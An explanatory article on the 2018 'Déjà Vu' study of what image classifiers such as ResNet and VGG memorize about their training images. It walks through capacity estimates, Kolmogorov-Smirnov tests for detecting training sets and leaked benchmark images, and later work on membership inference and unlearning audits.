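# "Déjà Vu" (2018): the study by Sablayrolles, Douze, Schmid and Jégou of what image classifiers remember about their training images

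## What was known about memorization in image classifiers before September 2018

A neural network that learns to recognize objects from a large collection of labelled photographs can retain traces of those particular photographs. In *Déjà Vu*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018) call this implicit memorization when it occurs in an ordinary classifier, which is trained only to name what a picture shows. They distinguish it from explicit memorization, in which a network is trained purely to store images. They asked how many images a network can store explicitly, and what an ordinary classifier reveals about which pictures it was trained on.

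"Déjà Vu" is a preprint dated September 19, 2018. Alexandre Sablayrolles, Matthijs Douze and Hervé Jégou worked at Facebook AI Research, and Cordelia Schmid worked at Inria, the French national research institute for computing. Sablayrolles was also affiliated with Inria. The title echoes a user study from 2000 on authenticating people by their ability to recognize a set of images. Detecting which images a model was trained on would help a photographer who wants to know whether a company used her pictures, and benchmark organizers who want to know whether a competitor trained on the test images.

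### How a classifier learns

The classifiers discussed here are convolutional networks (ConvNets), with VGG-16 and ResNet-101 as the main examples. They apply small filters across the whole image, layer after layer, to turn its pixels into one probability per class. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, millions of adjustable numbers that start out random.

A classifier with three classes (dog, cat and horse) might output probabilities of 0.70 for dog, 0.20 for cat and 0.10 for horse when given a training photo of a dog. The confidence is the highest of these, 0.70. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If the label had been "cat", the confidence would still be 0.70, but the loss would be −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Training computes how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss, then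 moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. This is repeated, one batch of images at a time, for many full passes over the training set, each of which is called an epoch.

After many epochs, the network may give the dog photo a probability of 0.99 for "dog", which is a loss of 0.01. It may give only 0.60, a loss of 0.51, for a held-out dog photo, one from the same source that the developers kept out of training. A model overfits when it does markedly better on its training images than on held-out ones. Developers reduce overfitting with data augmentation, which gives the network a randomly altered copy of the image at each epoch, mirrored (a flip) or shifted and cut (a crop). The network then rarely gets exactly the same pixels twice, and it has to answer "dog" for all the copies.

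### Random labels and the capacity to memorize

The most direct evidence that ordinary networks can memorize came from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. The new labels had no connection to the pictures, so a network could only get them right by storing them image by image. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, got 100% of the training labels right. The researchers had not retuned anything for the random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On test images the network scored 9.78%, which is chance, compared with 85.75% when it was trained on the true labels with no measures against overfitting.

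On Imagenet, with over a million training images in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network reproduced 95.20% of the random labels. Sablayrolles and colleagues describe this as a perfect fit, which overstates it a little. Zhang and colleagues thought tuning would probably produce a perfect fit, but they had not tried it. A more serious limit is that they used no data augmentation in any of their random-label runs on Imagenet. Their runs with true labels give an idea of how much augmentation matters. Without augmentation or any other regularization (measures against overfitting), Inception V3 scored 99.53% on training images and 59.80% on test images, a gap of almost 40 points. Augmentation alone reduced the gap to about 19 points, with 92.33% in training and 72.95% in testing.

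They also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n distinct points in d dimensions. The construction uses d weights to project the points onto a line at distinct positions. It then places a threshold just below each point and gives each threshold a unit that responds only to points above it. Setting the units' output weights in order, from the lowest point to the highest, gives each point the right value without changing the output for any point below it.

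None of this explains why the same networks do well on new images when trained on real labels. On the classical view, a model that can fit anything should generalize badly, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the networks' ability to do both as a puzzle.

The random-label experiments also don't establish how many labels a network can memorize. For that, Sablayrolles and colleagues used an estimate for single-layer networks from David MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference & Learning Algorithms* (2002). MacKay imagines a sender and a receiver who both hold the same n vectors, each with d components. To transmit one binary label per vector, the sender trains a single-layer network with d weights to predict the labels and sends only the weights. The receiver then runs the network on the vectors to recover the labels. MacKay showed that this works for every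 possible labelling up to n = d and with high probability up to n = 2d, but almost never beyond that. So d weights can store about 2d binary labels, or 2 bits per parameter.

By that estimate, memorizing the random CIFAR10 labels required only about a twentieth of the network's nominal capacity. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits, while 1.65 million parameters at 2 bits each would hold 3.3 million. However, MacKay's figure is for one layer, and applying it to deep networks is an assumption.

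*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017; cited in the 2018 preprint under co-author David Krueger's name) argued that the ability to memorize noise, seen in the random-label result, does not mean that a network treats real data the same way. In one experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a plain, fully connected network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. With pure noise as input, all the examples were about equally hard, as one would expect if the network has to learn each one separately.

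In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues randomized only some of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, so it had learned the shared patterns before the arbitrary labels. Dropout, a regularization method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced memorization of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. The researchers concluded that how much a network memorizes depends on the data as well as on its size and training. Their evidence comes from two small datasets, CIFAR10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their conclusion still matters for the later work, because the number of random labels a network can hold does not reliably predict what it will retain about photographs that have patterns in common.

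Even training on random labels may involve more than memorization. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training networks on random labels first sometimes helped them learn new images afterward, but sometimes hindered them because their later layers had become too specialized.

Sablayrolles and colleagues point out that random-label experiments do not define what the network should output for an image outside the training set. A network that has stored the label of every training image may have no way to indicate that an image is new.

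### Telling training images from others

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given example was in a trained model's training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, treated it as a privacy problem. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease. Shokri and colleagues assumed black-box access, where the attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs but cannot inspect the parameters (white-box access includes the parameters).

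The attacker does not know how the target model's outputs for its training examples differ from its outputs for other examples. Shokri and colleagues addressed this with shadow models, which are several models that the attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. She knows which records each shadow model was trained on. She runs each one on its own training records and on an equal number of other records, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". She then trains another classifier, the attack model, on these labeled outputs and applies it to the outputs of the target.

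With 100 shadow models, the attack worked well on small images. The researchers measured precision, the share of images called members that really were members, where guessing would give 0.5. For CIFAR-10, the median precision fell from 0.78 with 2,500 training images to 0.71 with 15,000. For CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes, it was still 0.97 with 29,540 training images. But the target networks were poor. The largest reached test accuracies of only 60% and 20% on the two datasets, and the researchers called them heavily overfitted, so it was hard to tell from these results how much a good classifier would reveal.

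Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, quantified the link between overfitting and membership inference. In their setup, a coin flip decides whether an attacker receives an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source, and she has to guess which. Her advantage is the rate at which she calls training examples "members" minus the rate at which she calls fresh ones "members", so random guessing scores 0 and perfect success scores 1. Suppose she says "member" whenever the model classifies the example correctly. If the model is right on 100% of training images and 80% of fresh ones, her advantage is 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20, which is the gap between training and test accuracy. More generally, for any loss bounded by B, a similar attack has an advantage equal to the gap in average loss between fresh and training examples, divided by B, so a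 classifier that overfits always leaks some information about membership.

They also tried a loss-threshold test, which classifies an image as a training image when its loss is below the average training loss, a number that developers often publish. The test needs one query to the model and no shadow models, and it did nearly as well on two of the three datasets in their comparison.

| Dataset | Precision, loss-threshold test (Yeom and colleagues) | Precision, shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) |
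|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72–0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 |

MNIST classifiers hardly overfit, and neither attack does much better than guessing on them. But a model can leak its training data even when its training and test accuracy are close. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a training program that secretly adds extra examples to the training set. The program uses secret keys to derive scrambled inputs and arbitrary labels from each real image. Anyone who holds the keys can repeat the derivation for a suspect image and check whether the network returns the expected labels. In the larger MNIST networks, training and test accuracy differed by less than 0.02, yet the attack had an advantage of at least 0.9. Because the leak was planted on purpose, the experiment shows what a network that generalizes well can store, but gives little evidence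 of what it memorizes in honest training.

### Dataset bias

A test for training images can also succeed by detecting differences between image collections rather than memorization. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve well-known collections an image came from, a task they called Name That Dataset. After training on 1,000 images from each collection, it identified the right collection for new images 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Part of this accuracy came from obvious differences in subject, such as city scenes in one collection and landscapes in another. But when they repeated the test using only cut-out pictures of cars from five collections, the classifier still scored 61%, against 20% by chance. One collection had a bias towards side views and another towards racing cars.

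The effect persists in larger and more varied collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a modern network identified which of three large web collections a held-out image came from with 84.7% accuracy, where chance is a third. The network had not been trained on those images, so memory of individual pictures cannot explain its accuracy.

How strongly a result supports memorization depends on the choice of comparison images. If a classifier trained on Imagenet is more confident about its training photos than about random holiday snaps, that may only be because Imagenet pictures resemble one another. Comparing training images with held-out images from the same collection rules out that explanation and is a much harder test.

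### The gap in 2018 and the images used to fill it

Sablayrolles and colleagues observed that earlier work on membership inference had mostly used small datasets like CIFAR10, or larger ones without data augmentation. They knew of no analysis of overfitting and memorization for a modern network such as ResNet-101 trained on Imagenet. The Imagenet training set is more than forty times the size of the largest CIFAR training set that Shokri and colleagues attacked. Augmentation also shrinks the gap that the known attacks exploit, so nobody could assume that those attacks would work on such a network.

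The preprint uses four large public image collections. The version of Imagenet used for a 2012 recognition contest has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, with 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which are held out from training and have public labels. Imagenet-22k is the full collection it was taken from, with 21,783 classes of very unequal size. Yfcc100M contains 99.2 million photos that were not collected for classification. Tiny Images contains 79 million low-resolution images, and CIFAR10 is a labelled subset of it.

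Collections of this size contain many duplicate images, which would spoil the experiments. Suppose a network must learn to answer "yes" to a chosen set of images and "no" to all others. If one copy of a photo is in the set and another is outside it, the network is trained to give both answers to the same picture, and recognizing the copy outside the set counts as a mistake.

Exact copies are easy to find, but resized, re-encoded or slightly cropped ones are not. The researchers therefore summarized each image with GIST, a hand-designed numerical description of its overall appearance, and linked each image to its nearest neighbours. They kept only the links with a distance of 0.001 or less, treated each cluster of linked images as one picture, and removed all but one image from each cluster.

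| Collection | Images | Distinct groups | Duplicates | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenet-22k | 14,197,087 | 12,720,164 | 10.4% | removed |
| Tiny Images | 79,302,017 | 71,726,550 | 9.5% | removed |
| Imagenet, training set | 1,281,167 | 1,267,936 | 1% | kept |

The researchers also removed 930,757 images from Imagenet-22k that overlapped with the smaller Imagenet, so that the two collections could serve as separate sources. The largest clusters of duplicates in Imagenet-22k were error pages that photo sites had returned in place of missing pictures. The next largest was a photograph of a flower filed under 72 different categories, apparently because the annotators could not agree on the species. The researchers call their distance threshold conservative and arbitrary, and they admit that what counts as a duplicate is unclear for consecutive video frames or two photos of the same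 painting, for example. Some such pairs probably remain in the cleaned collections.

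## The 2018 experiments on storing chosen images and recognizing whole datasets

### Storing chosen images

Sablayrolles and colleagues extended the random-label experiments so that images outside the training set also had a correct answer. They picked n images at random from a large pool, replaced the network's usual classes with a yes-or-no output, and trained it to answer "in" for the chosen images and "out" for all others. Because the images were chosen at random, they share no feature that distinguishes them from the rest, so the network still has to memorize.

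In each epoch, the network received the n chosen images and n random images from the rest of the pool, the "out" images. With 20,000 chosen images and a pool of 15 million, 100 epochs would cover at most 2 million "out" images, so the network can't rely on learning them one at a time.

The memory this requires follows from a count. If the pool and the chosen images together number N, there are "N choose n" possible selections, and singling out one of them takes C(n) = log2(N choose n) bits. When n is much smaller than N, the number of selections is about Nⁿ/n!, and Stirling's approximation puts n! at roughly (n/e)ⁿ. Substituting gives

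C(n) ≈ log2 (eN/n)ⁿ = n log2(N/n) + n/ln 2.

The cost grows almost in proportion to the number of chosen images, while doubling the pool adds only one bit per chosen image.

To predict how many images a network could store, the researchers also assumed that it holds one bit per parameter. They cited MacKay's analysis, although his own estimate for a single layer was two bits per parameter. They tested the prediction on three small ConvNets, called TinyNets, with 90,000, 300,000 and 2 million parameters, using N = 15 million images from Tiny Images. For TinyNet-2, which has 300,000 parameters, setting C(n) equal to 300,000 bits gives about 28,600 images, at 10.5 bits each. Two bits per parameter would give about 64,500 images.

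Accuracy, measured on equal numbers of "in" and "out" images, declined gradually as n grew. The researchers report that the decline began around the theoretical capacity. Without data augmentation, TinyNet-2 identified 20,000 images with 90% accuracy. With random flips and shifts of up to one pixel, it identified 10,000 at the same accuracy. These changes produced 18 versions of each image (nine positions, each mirrored or not), so a network that had to store every version separately would have identified only about 1,100 images. TinyNet-2 identified nine times as many because what it learned about one version largely carried over to the others.

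The match with the predicted limit is weaker than it looks, because C(n) is the cost of a perfect memory and 90% accuracy is not perfect. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, derived the cost when a memory may make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly rejects a fraction a of the chosen items and wrongly accepts a fraction b of the others. If the chosen items are rare in the pool, the minimum number of bits per chosen item is

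(1 − a) log2((1 − a)/b) + a log2(a/(1 − b)).

With 10% errors of each kind, this comes to about 2.5 bits per image. Storing 20,000 images at 90% accuracy therefore requires only about 51,000 bits, whereas storing them perfectly would take about 220,000. The 51,000 bits amount to a sixth of a bit for each of TinyNet-2's parameters, so the experiment doesn't confirm the assumption of one bit per parameter.

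The formula helps explain why accuracy declines gradually as more images are stored. A memory that accepts every chosen image (a = 0) needs log2(1/b) bits for each. If it has 300,000 bits, 28,600 images get 10.5 bits each, and it wrongly accepts about 0.07% of other images. With 100,000 images, each gets 3 bits and false acceptances rise to 12.5%, but accuracy is still about 94%. TinyNet-2 fell to 90% with a fifth as many images, so it was well short of using one bit per parameter efficiently.

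### Later estimates of storage capacity

More recent work has measured storage capacity directly, mostly in Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token was drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and a whole sequence carried 704. General knowledge can't help predict random tokens, so if the trained model can be used to encode a sequence in 300 bits, the model must have stored the other 404. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

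Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement and got a similar value, but only after long training. The same model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also studied LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of a frozen model. They found that adapters of equal size stored different amounts depending on which part of the network they modified.

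Guo and Li's experiment is closest to the 2018 task. They chose 15,145 random strings of 15 letters and trained small Transformers to accept these and reject all other strings of that length. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small Transformers to memorize random labels, which resembles MacKay's setting.

| Source | Network | Stored material | Bits per parameter |
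|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Ye | small Transformers | random labels | about 0.785 |
| Guo and Li | small Transformers | which strings are "in" | about 2 |
| Tan and colleagues | LoRA adapters on a small language model | random sequences | 2.0–3.4 |
| Morris and colleagues | GPT-style models | random sequences | about 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | the same small language model, all parameters | random sequences | 3.95 |

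One bit per parameter is the right order of magnitude, but the figure varies about fivefold depending on the network, the data and the length of training. None of these measurements used ConvNets or photographs, so they can't determine the right value for TinyNet-2.

### Large networks and the claimed upper bound

Sablayrolles and colleagues repeated the in/out task with full-size networks and photographs from Yfcc100M. They used VGG-16 (140 million parameters), ResNet-18 (11.7 million) and ResNet-101, with either 10,000 or 100,000 chosen images. The networks needed about as many epochs for 100,000 images as for 10,000, but each epoch took ten times as long. The longest run lasted four days on four graphics processors. Using flips as much as doubled the number of epochs the ResNets needed. VGG-16 generally learned faster and handled shifted crops better.

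The filters in the first layer of ResNet-18 give some idea of how much of the network's capacity the task used. After training on 10,000 images, the filters were still noisy. The researchers suggest that the network had enough spare capacity to fit the images without moving these filters far from their random starting values. With 100,000 images and shifted crops, each filter took on a nearly uniform color, which makes the output less sensitive to small shifts.

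These runs were far below any limit the formula predicts. The preprint does not give the size of the pool, but even if it included all 99.2 million photographs in the collection, C(n) is only about 147,000 bits for 10,000 images and 1.14 million for 100,000. At one bit per parameter, the larger set would fill about 10% of ResNet-18 and less than 1% of VGG-16. VGG-16 has more parameters than the collection has photographs, so at that rate it could record whether each photograph was in the set. The experiments show that ordinary training can store a large set of photographs, but they do not show the maximum size of such a set.

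The researchers nevertheless say the experiments give an approximate upper bound for membership inference. They reason that a model that cannot perfectly remember a set of images when trained to do so will probably not remember all of its training images when trained to classify. That is plausible, since a network should store at least as much when storage is the whole task. But membership inference doesn't require remembering every image. An attacker who is right 60% of the time does better than guessing, and by Guo and Li's formula that accuracy needs only about 0.12 bits per image, compared with ten or more for perfect storage. An attack may also work well on a minority of images that left strong traces in the model and fail on the rest.

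Morris and colleagues found a similar separation in language models trained on real text. They compared membership inference based on the loss with extraction, in which the model has to reproduce the rest of a training passage given its beginning. In some cases membership inference scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but no passages could be extracted. The score fell toward 0.5 as the training data outgrew the model's capacity. So capacity limits how well membership inference works on average, but it can still show a good deal about membership when the model is far from a perfect record of its data.

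### Recognizing a dataset from a group of images

The second set of experiments tests whether a group of images came from the training set of an ordinary classifier, one that was not trained to store images. This is easier than judging one image because weak evidence from each image can add up across the group.

The test relies on the classifier's confidence. For any set of images, a cumulative curve shows the share of images at or below each confidence value. If 10% of the images in one set and 25% of those in another have a confidence of 0.8 or less, the gap between the two curves at 0.8 is 0.15. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) distance is the largest gap between the curves. It is 0 for identical curves and 1 for sets whose confidence ranges don't overlap.

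In the first scenario, an attacker has a set of images that all come from one of two known sources. She computes the K-S distance from her sample to each source and assigns the sample to the nearer one. Sablayrolles and colleagues applied this rule to classifiers trained on the Imagenet training set. They needed 10 to 20 images to tell training images from Yfcc100M photographs, about as many for Imagenet-22k, and about 500 for Imagenet validation images. The test was easier on networks with higher capacity, which tend to overfit more.

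The sample sizes differ because of random variation, which makes a sample's curve differ from that of its own source by about 0.19 on average for 20 images and 0.04 for 500. Twenty images are therefore enough to reveal a large difference between sources, but not a small one.

Most of the difference from Yfcc100M and Imagenet-22k probably comes from the dataset bias that Torralba and Efros described, since most of Imagenet-22k belongs to classes outside the 1,000 that the network learned, and Yfcc100M does not represent particular classes. Only the 500-image comparison almost completely rules out this explanation, because it uses validation images, which belong to the same 1,000 classes.

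According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers took the training images from the existing Imagenet collection and gathered more images for validation and testing by the same strategy. But *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) notes that the training images came from several search engines and the validation images almost entirely from the photo site Flickr. Small differences in how images are collected can greatly affect accuracy. The 2019 study built three new, correctly labelled test sets from one pool of Flickr images, varying only the level of agreement among human annotators needed to include an image. Existing classifiers were on average about 14 percentage points more accurate on the easiest set than on the hardest.

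Some of the gap in confidence between training and validation images could therefore come from how the pictures were chosen. The gap was larger for networks that overfit more, which suggests that memorization also contributes. Splitting one collection at random and training on half of it would have given the group test a cleaner comparison.

### Detecting leaked validation images

The second scenario is a check for cheating or carelessness in benchmarks. The labels of Imagenet's validation images are public, so a competitor can train on some of these images and report an inflated validation accuracy, a problem known as leakage. The researchers assume that nobody has trained on the official test images, because their labels are not public. Anyone can compute a model's confidence on both sets, since confidence doesn't depend on the correct label.

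If no leakage has occurred, the confidence curves for validation and test images should be alike. The test starts from that assumption and rejects it when the K-S distance between the two sets exceeds a threshold. For n validation and m test images, both large, the threshold is

t = c(α) √((n + m)/(nm)), with c(α) = √(−½ ln(α/2)),

where α is the accepted probability of raising a false alarm. The preprint does not give n and m. Assuming that the researchers used all 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images, the square root in t is about 0.0055. For α = 0.01, c(α) is about 1.63 and t is about 0.009. A gap of just under one percentage point between the curves is then enough to reject the assumption.

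Each class has 50 validation images, so leaking one image per class means training on 2% of the validation set. The researchers trained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 with five amounts of leakage and computed a p-value for each. The p-value is the probability of a K-S distance at least as large as the observed one if there had been no leakage.

| Leaked images per class | Share of validation set | p-value, ResNet-18 | p-value, VGG-16 |
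|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.888 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.228 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 20% | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 20 | 40% | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Small leaks are hard to detect because the images that didn't leak dilute the effect. For example, if the curves for trained-on and unseen images were 0.07 apart, a 2% leak would shift the validation curve by at most 0.0014 and a 10% leak by at most 0.007, both below the threshold of 0.009. A 20% leak would shift it by 0.014, which is above the threshold.

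Sablayrolles and colleagues write that one cannot claim leakage has happened with five or fewer leaked images per class. That holds for ResNet-18 at the usual 5% significance level, but for VGG-16 the p-value at five images per class is 0.014, which is significant at 5% though not at 1%. The preprint does not set a significance level, so the number of leaked images needed to claim leakage depends on how much harm a false accusation would do.

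The test also assumes that validation and test images are otherwise interchangeable. The organizers divided their additional images between the two sets at random, but according to the 2019 study they refreshed both sets in various years. The table has no row for zero leakage, but the high p-values at one image per class suggest that the two sets hardly differ without it. With other benchmarks, an examiner would need to check this first, because with so many images even a harmless difference in how they were collected could produce a very low p-value.

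### Checking whether a model has forgotten data

The K-S test soon found a use in medicine. If a hospital withdraws from a joint project and asks for its data to be removed from the model, someone has to check that this has happened. Liu and Tsaftaris (2020), in *Have you forgotten?*, proposed such a check and explicitly credited the 2018 preprint for the K-S distance. They added two reference models, similar to the shadow models of Shokri and colleagues. An auditor trains one model on the withdrawn data and another, the calibration model, on different data for the same task. She then runs the withdrawn data through both of them and through the model under suspicion, and computes

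ρ = (distance from the withdrawn-data model to the suspect model) / (distance from the withdrawn-data model to the calibration model).

Each distance is the K-S distance between two models' curves of the probability given to the correct class. If the suspect model is at least as far from the withdrawn-data model as the calibration model is, ρ is 1 or more, and the auditor concludes that the suspect model has forgotten the data. If ρ is below 1, the auditor concludes that it hasn't.

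Liu and Tsaftaris tested this check on handwritten digits (MNIST), using photographed house numbers (SVHN) for calibration. They also tested it on heart scans from a stronger scanner, using scans from a weaker one for calibration. The check gave the right answer every time.

| Share of the withdrawn data used in training | ρ, digits | ρ, heart scans |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.09–1.12 | 1.03–1.15 |
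| 10% | 0.094 | 0.750 |
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.685 |
| all | 0.049 | 0.133 |

But in these comparisons, the models that had not used the withdrawn data had not trained on any images from the same source either, a weakness that the 500-image comparison largely avoided. Adding only 10% of the MNIST digits lowered ρ almost as much as adding all of them, though 90% of the images in question were still new to the model. The low ρ seems to reflect familiarity with handwritten digits in general more than memory of particular ones.

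Huang, Li and Li (2021), in *EMA*, tested the missing case by training a model on 10,000 MNIST images and running the check on 2,000 others that it had never used. Even with a calibration set in which 90% of the images were intact, ρ was 0.86, so an auditor would have wrongly concluded that the model still remembered the 2,000 images. The check could also wrongly classify training data as forgotten. This happened with some digits when the researchers rotated 40% of the calibration images or added noise to them. With chest X-rays, all five groups of training images scored between 1.19 and 1.23 with an undamaged calibration set, so an auditor would have certified the removal of data that the model had used.

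Huang and colleagues replaced the comparison of curves with a separate judgment on each image. They based it on whether the model classified the image correctly, the probability it assigned to the correct class and how concentrated its probabilities were, and combined the judgments in a statistical test for the whole group. The test gave the right answer in the same digit and X-ray experiments, including for images from the training source that had not been used in training.

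## Testing single images, from the 2018 experiments to the 2019 theory

To test single images, Sablayrolles and colleagues divided Imagenet's training images into two halves, each with half the images of every class. One half was the public set, which the attacker could use freely. From the other half, they set aside 50 images per class for evaluation and trained a network on the rest, about 590,000 private images. The attacker had to tell private images from evaluation images. Because both came from the same half, this test ruled out dataset bias, which their group test had not done.

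### Two simple tests

Both tests come from Yeom and colleagues. The simpler one, which calls every correctly classified image a training image, is right about a share p_train of the training images (the network's training accuracy) and a share 1 − p_test of the held-out ones. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy is

½ p_train + ½ (1 − p_test) = ½ + (p_train − p_test)/2.

The formula can also be used to calculate the network's accuracy gap from the test's success rate. For ResNet-101 without augmentation, the test was right 76.3% of the time, so the network must have been 2 × (76.3 − 50) = 52.6 percentage points more accurate on training images than on held-out ones.

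For the loss-threshold test, the 2018 researchers replaced the average training loss with an adjustable cut-off τ. If F_train(τ) and F_heldout(τ) are the shares of training and held-out images below the cut-off, the same reasoning gives an accuracy of

½ + ½ (F_train(τ) − F_heldout(τ)),

and the attacker wants the τ that makes this largest. She can estimate it from images whose status she knows, or from models that she trains herself. Unlike the first test, this one can separate two images that the network classifies correctly, such as a training photo with a loss of 0.01 and a held-out photo with a loss of 0.51. An appendix to the preprint proves that the K-S rule for groups, applied to one image, also reduces to a threshold, though on the confidence instead of the loss.

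| Network | Augmentation | Correct-prediction test | Implied accuracy gap (points) | Loss-threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | none | 76.3% | 52.6 | 90.4% |
| ResNet-101 | flips, shifts up to 5 pixels | 69.5% | 39.0 | 77.4% |
| ResNet-101 | flips, stronger crops | 65.4% | 30.8 | 68.0% |
| VGG-16 | none | 77.4% | 54.8 | 90.8% |
| VGG-16 | flips, shifts up to 5 pixels | 71.3% | 42.6 | 79.5% |
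| VGG-16 | flips, stronger crops | 63.8% | 27.6 | 64.3% |

Augmentation reduced the accuracy of both tests and removed most of the loss threshold's lead. The lead was 13 to 14 points without augmentation, but with the stronger crops it was 2.6 points for ResNet-101 and 0.5 for VGG-16, so knowing the exact loss was hardly more useful than knowing whether the model classified the image correctly.

Even with the stronger crops, the accuracy gap was 28 to 31 points. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on all of Imagenet with augmentation had a gap of about 19 points. Part of the difference may come from the smaller training set in the 2018 experiment. If so, the percentages in the table are too high for networks trained on all of Imagenet.

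### Networks without their last layers

Developers often take a network that someone else has trained, keep its lower layers and retrain the upper ones for a new task. The network then no longer outputs the original class probabilities, which both tests need. In Sablayrolles and colleagues' solution, the attacker trains new upper layers on the public images to recognize the original classes, then applies the usual tests. The new layers are trained without the private images, so any success must come from traces of those images in the lower layers.

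The researchers tried this with only the final (softmax) layer missing and with the last block missing. The last block is the fully connected layers in VGG-16, which hold most of its parameters, and the fourth stage in ResNet-101.

| Augmentation | ResNet-101, no softmax layer | VGG-16, no softmax layer | ResNet-101, no last block | VGG-16, no last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.4% | 74.8% | 53.1% | 51.7% |
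| flips, shifts up to 5 pixels | 65.7% | 67.3% | 53.1% | 52.2% |
| flips, stronger crops | 60.8% | 58.5% | 52.9% | 53.2% |

They also tried a more elaborate method for when the softmax layer is missing. They used 20 shadow models, matched the models' internal features to those of the target, and trained a classifier on the result. This method did worse in all six cases, with accuracies from 55.2% to 73.8%.

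The results without the softmax layer clearly support the claim that intermediate layers carry information about the training images, but the results without the last block are much weaker evidence. The preprint gives no margins of error. If the researchers tested all 50,000 evaluation images and as many private ones, sampling error would explain only a few tenths of a point, so 53% is probably not luck. But the VGG-16 figures rise slightly as augmentation increases, the reverse of the pattern everywhere else. This suggests something other than memorization, perhaps variation between training runs, can change these results by a point or more, which is a large part of the effect.

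A test with 53% accuracy is of little use for a single image, but it could still be useful for a collection. If the test errs equally often in both directions and its errors are independent, about 750 images are enough to tell with 95% accuracy whether a network was trained on all of them or none.

Later work on retrained networks gave conflicting results. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, trained a "teacher" network on the Caltech101 photo collection and then fine-tuned it into "student" networks for three other tasks. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random training image above a random held-out one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Caltech101 images, the AUC was 0.906 when they queried the teacher but 0.495 to 0.528 when they queried the students. They concluded that a student does not reveal whether an image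 was in the teacher's training set.

That conclusion is too general. The 2018 attacker had the original lower layers intact, whereas Zou and colleagues updated every layer of the students and could query only the outputs for the new tasks. They also used a single shadow model. Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, used 128, half of them trained on the target image. They fine-tuned all 128 for the new task and trained a classifier on the full set of output probabilities. In one example, training on a picture of a dugong made the fine-tuned models more confident in "elephant" and "platypus", although "dugong" was no longer a possible answer.

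In a case that favored the attack, Abascal and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a CIFAR-100 network, to sort images into broader versions of the same categories. Their membership test on the retrained network reached an AUC of 0.78 and an accuracy of 69%, compared with 0.83 and 75% for an attacker with access to the original network. So the outputs of a retrained network can still contain membership information, at least when the lower layers stay fixed and the new task is similar.

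Tests can also detect the images used for fine-tuning. Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) tested for these images, rather than the original training images, in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*. The strongest tests worked about equally well whether the developer had retrained only the last layer, a small set of added parameters or the whole network.

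Meehan and colleagues (2023) later used "déjà vu" in a different sense in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, a study of self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. They meant a model's ability to reveal the main object of a training photo from a crop that shows only the background. To rule out ordinary associations, such as water with fish, they compared the model with one that had not trained on the photo. This goes beyond membership inference, in which the attacker already has the whole image.

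### Why the loss might be enough

*Déjà Vu* noted that no known attack did substantially better with access to all the layers than with only the final output. The researchers found this counterintuitive, but their preliminary experiments gave the same result. The four researchers and Yann Ollivier, also of Facebook AI Research, offered an explanation in *White-box vs Black-box* (2019). The 2019 paper doesn't cite the preprint, but its Imagenet table repeats the 2018 numbers, so the two tables report the same experiment, not a replication.

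The explanation treats training as a random draw of the parameters θ. It assumes that the probability of drawing a particular θ is proportional to

exp(−(total loss of θ on the training set)/T).

Parameters that fit the training set well are exponentially more likely, and the "temperature" T sets how random the draw is.

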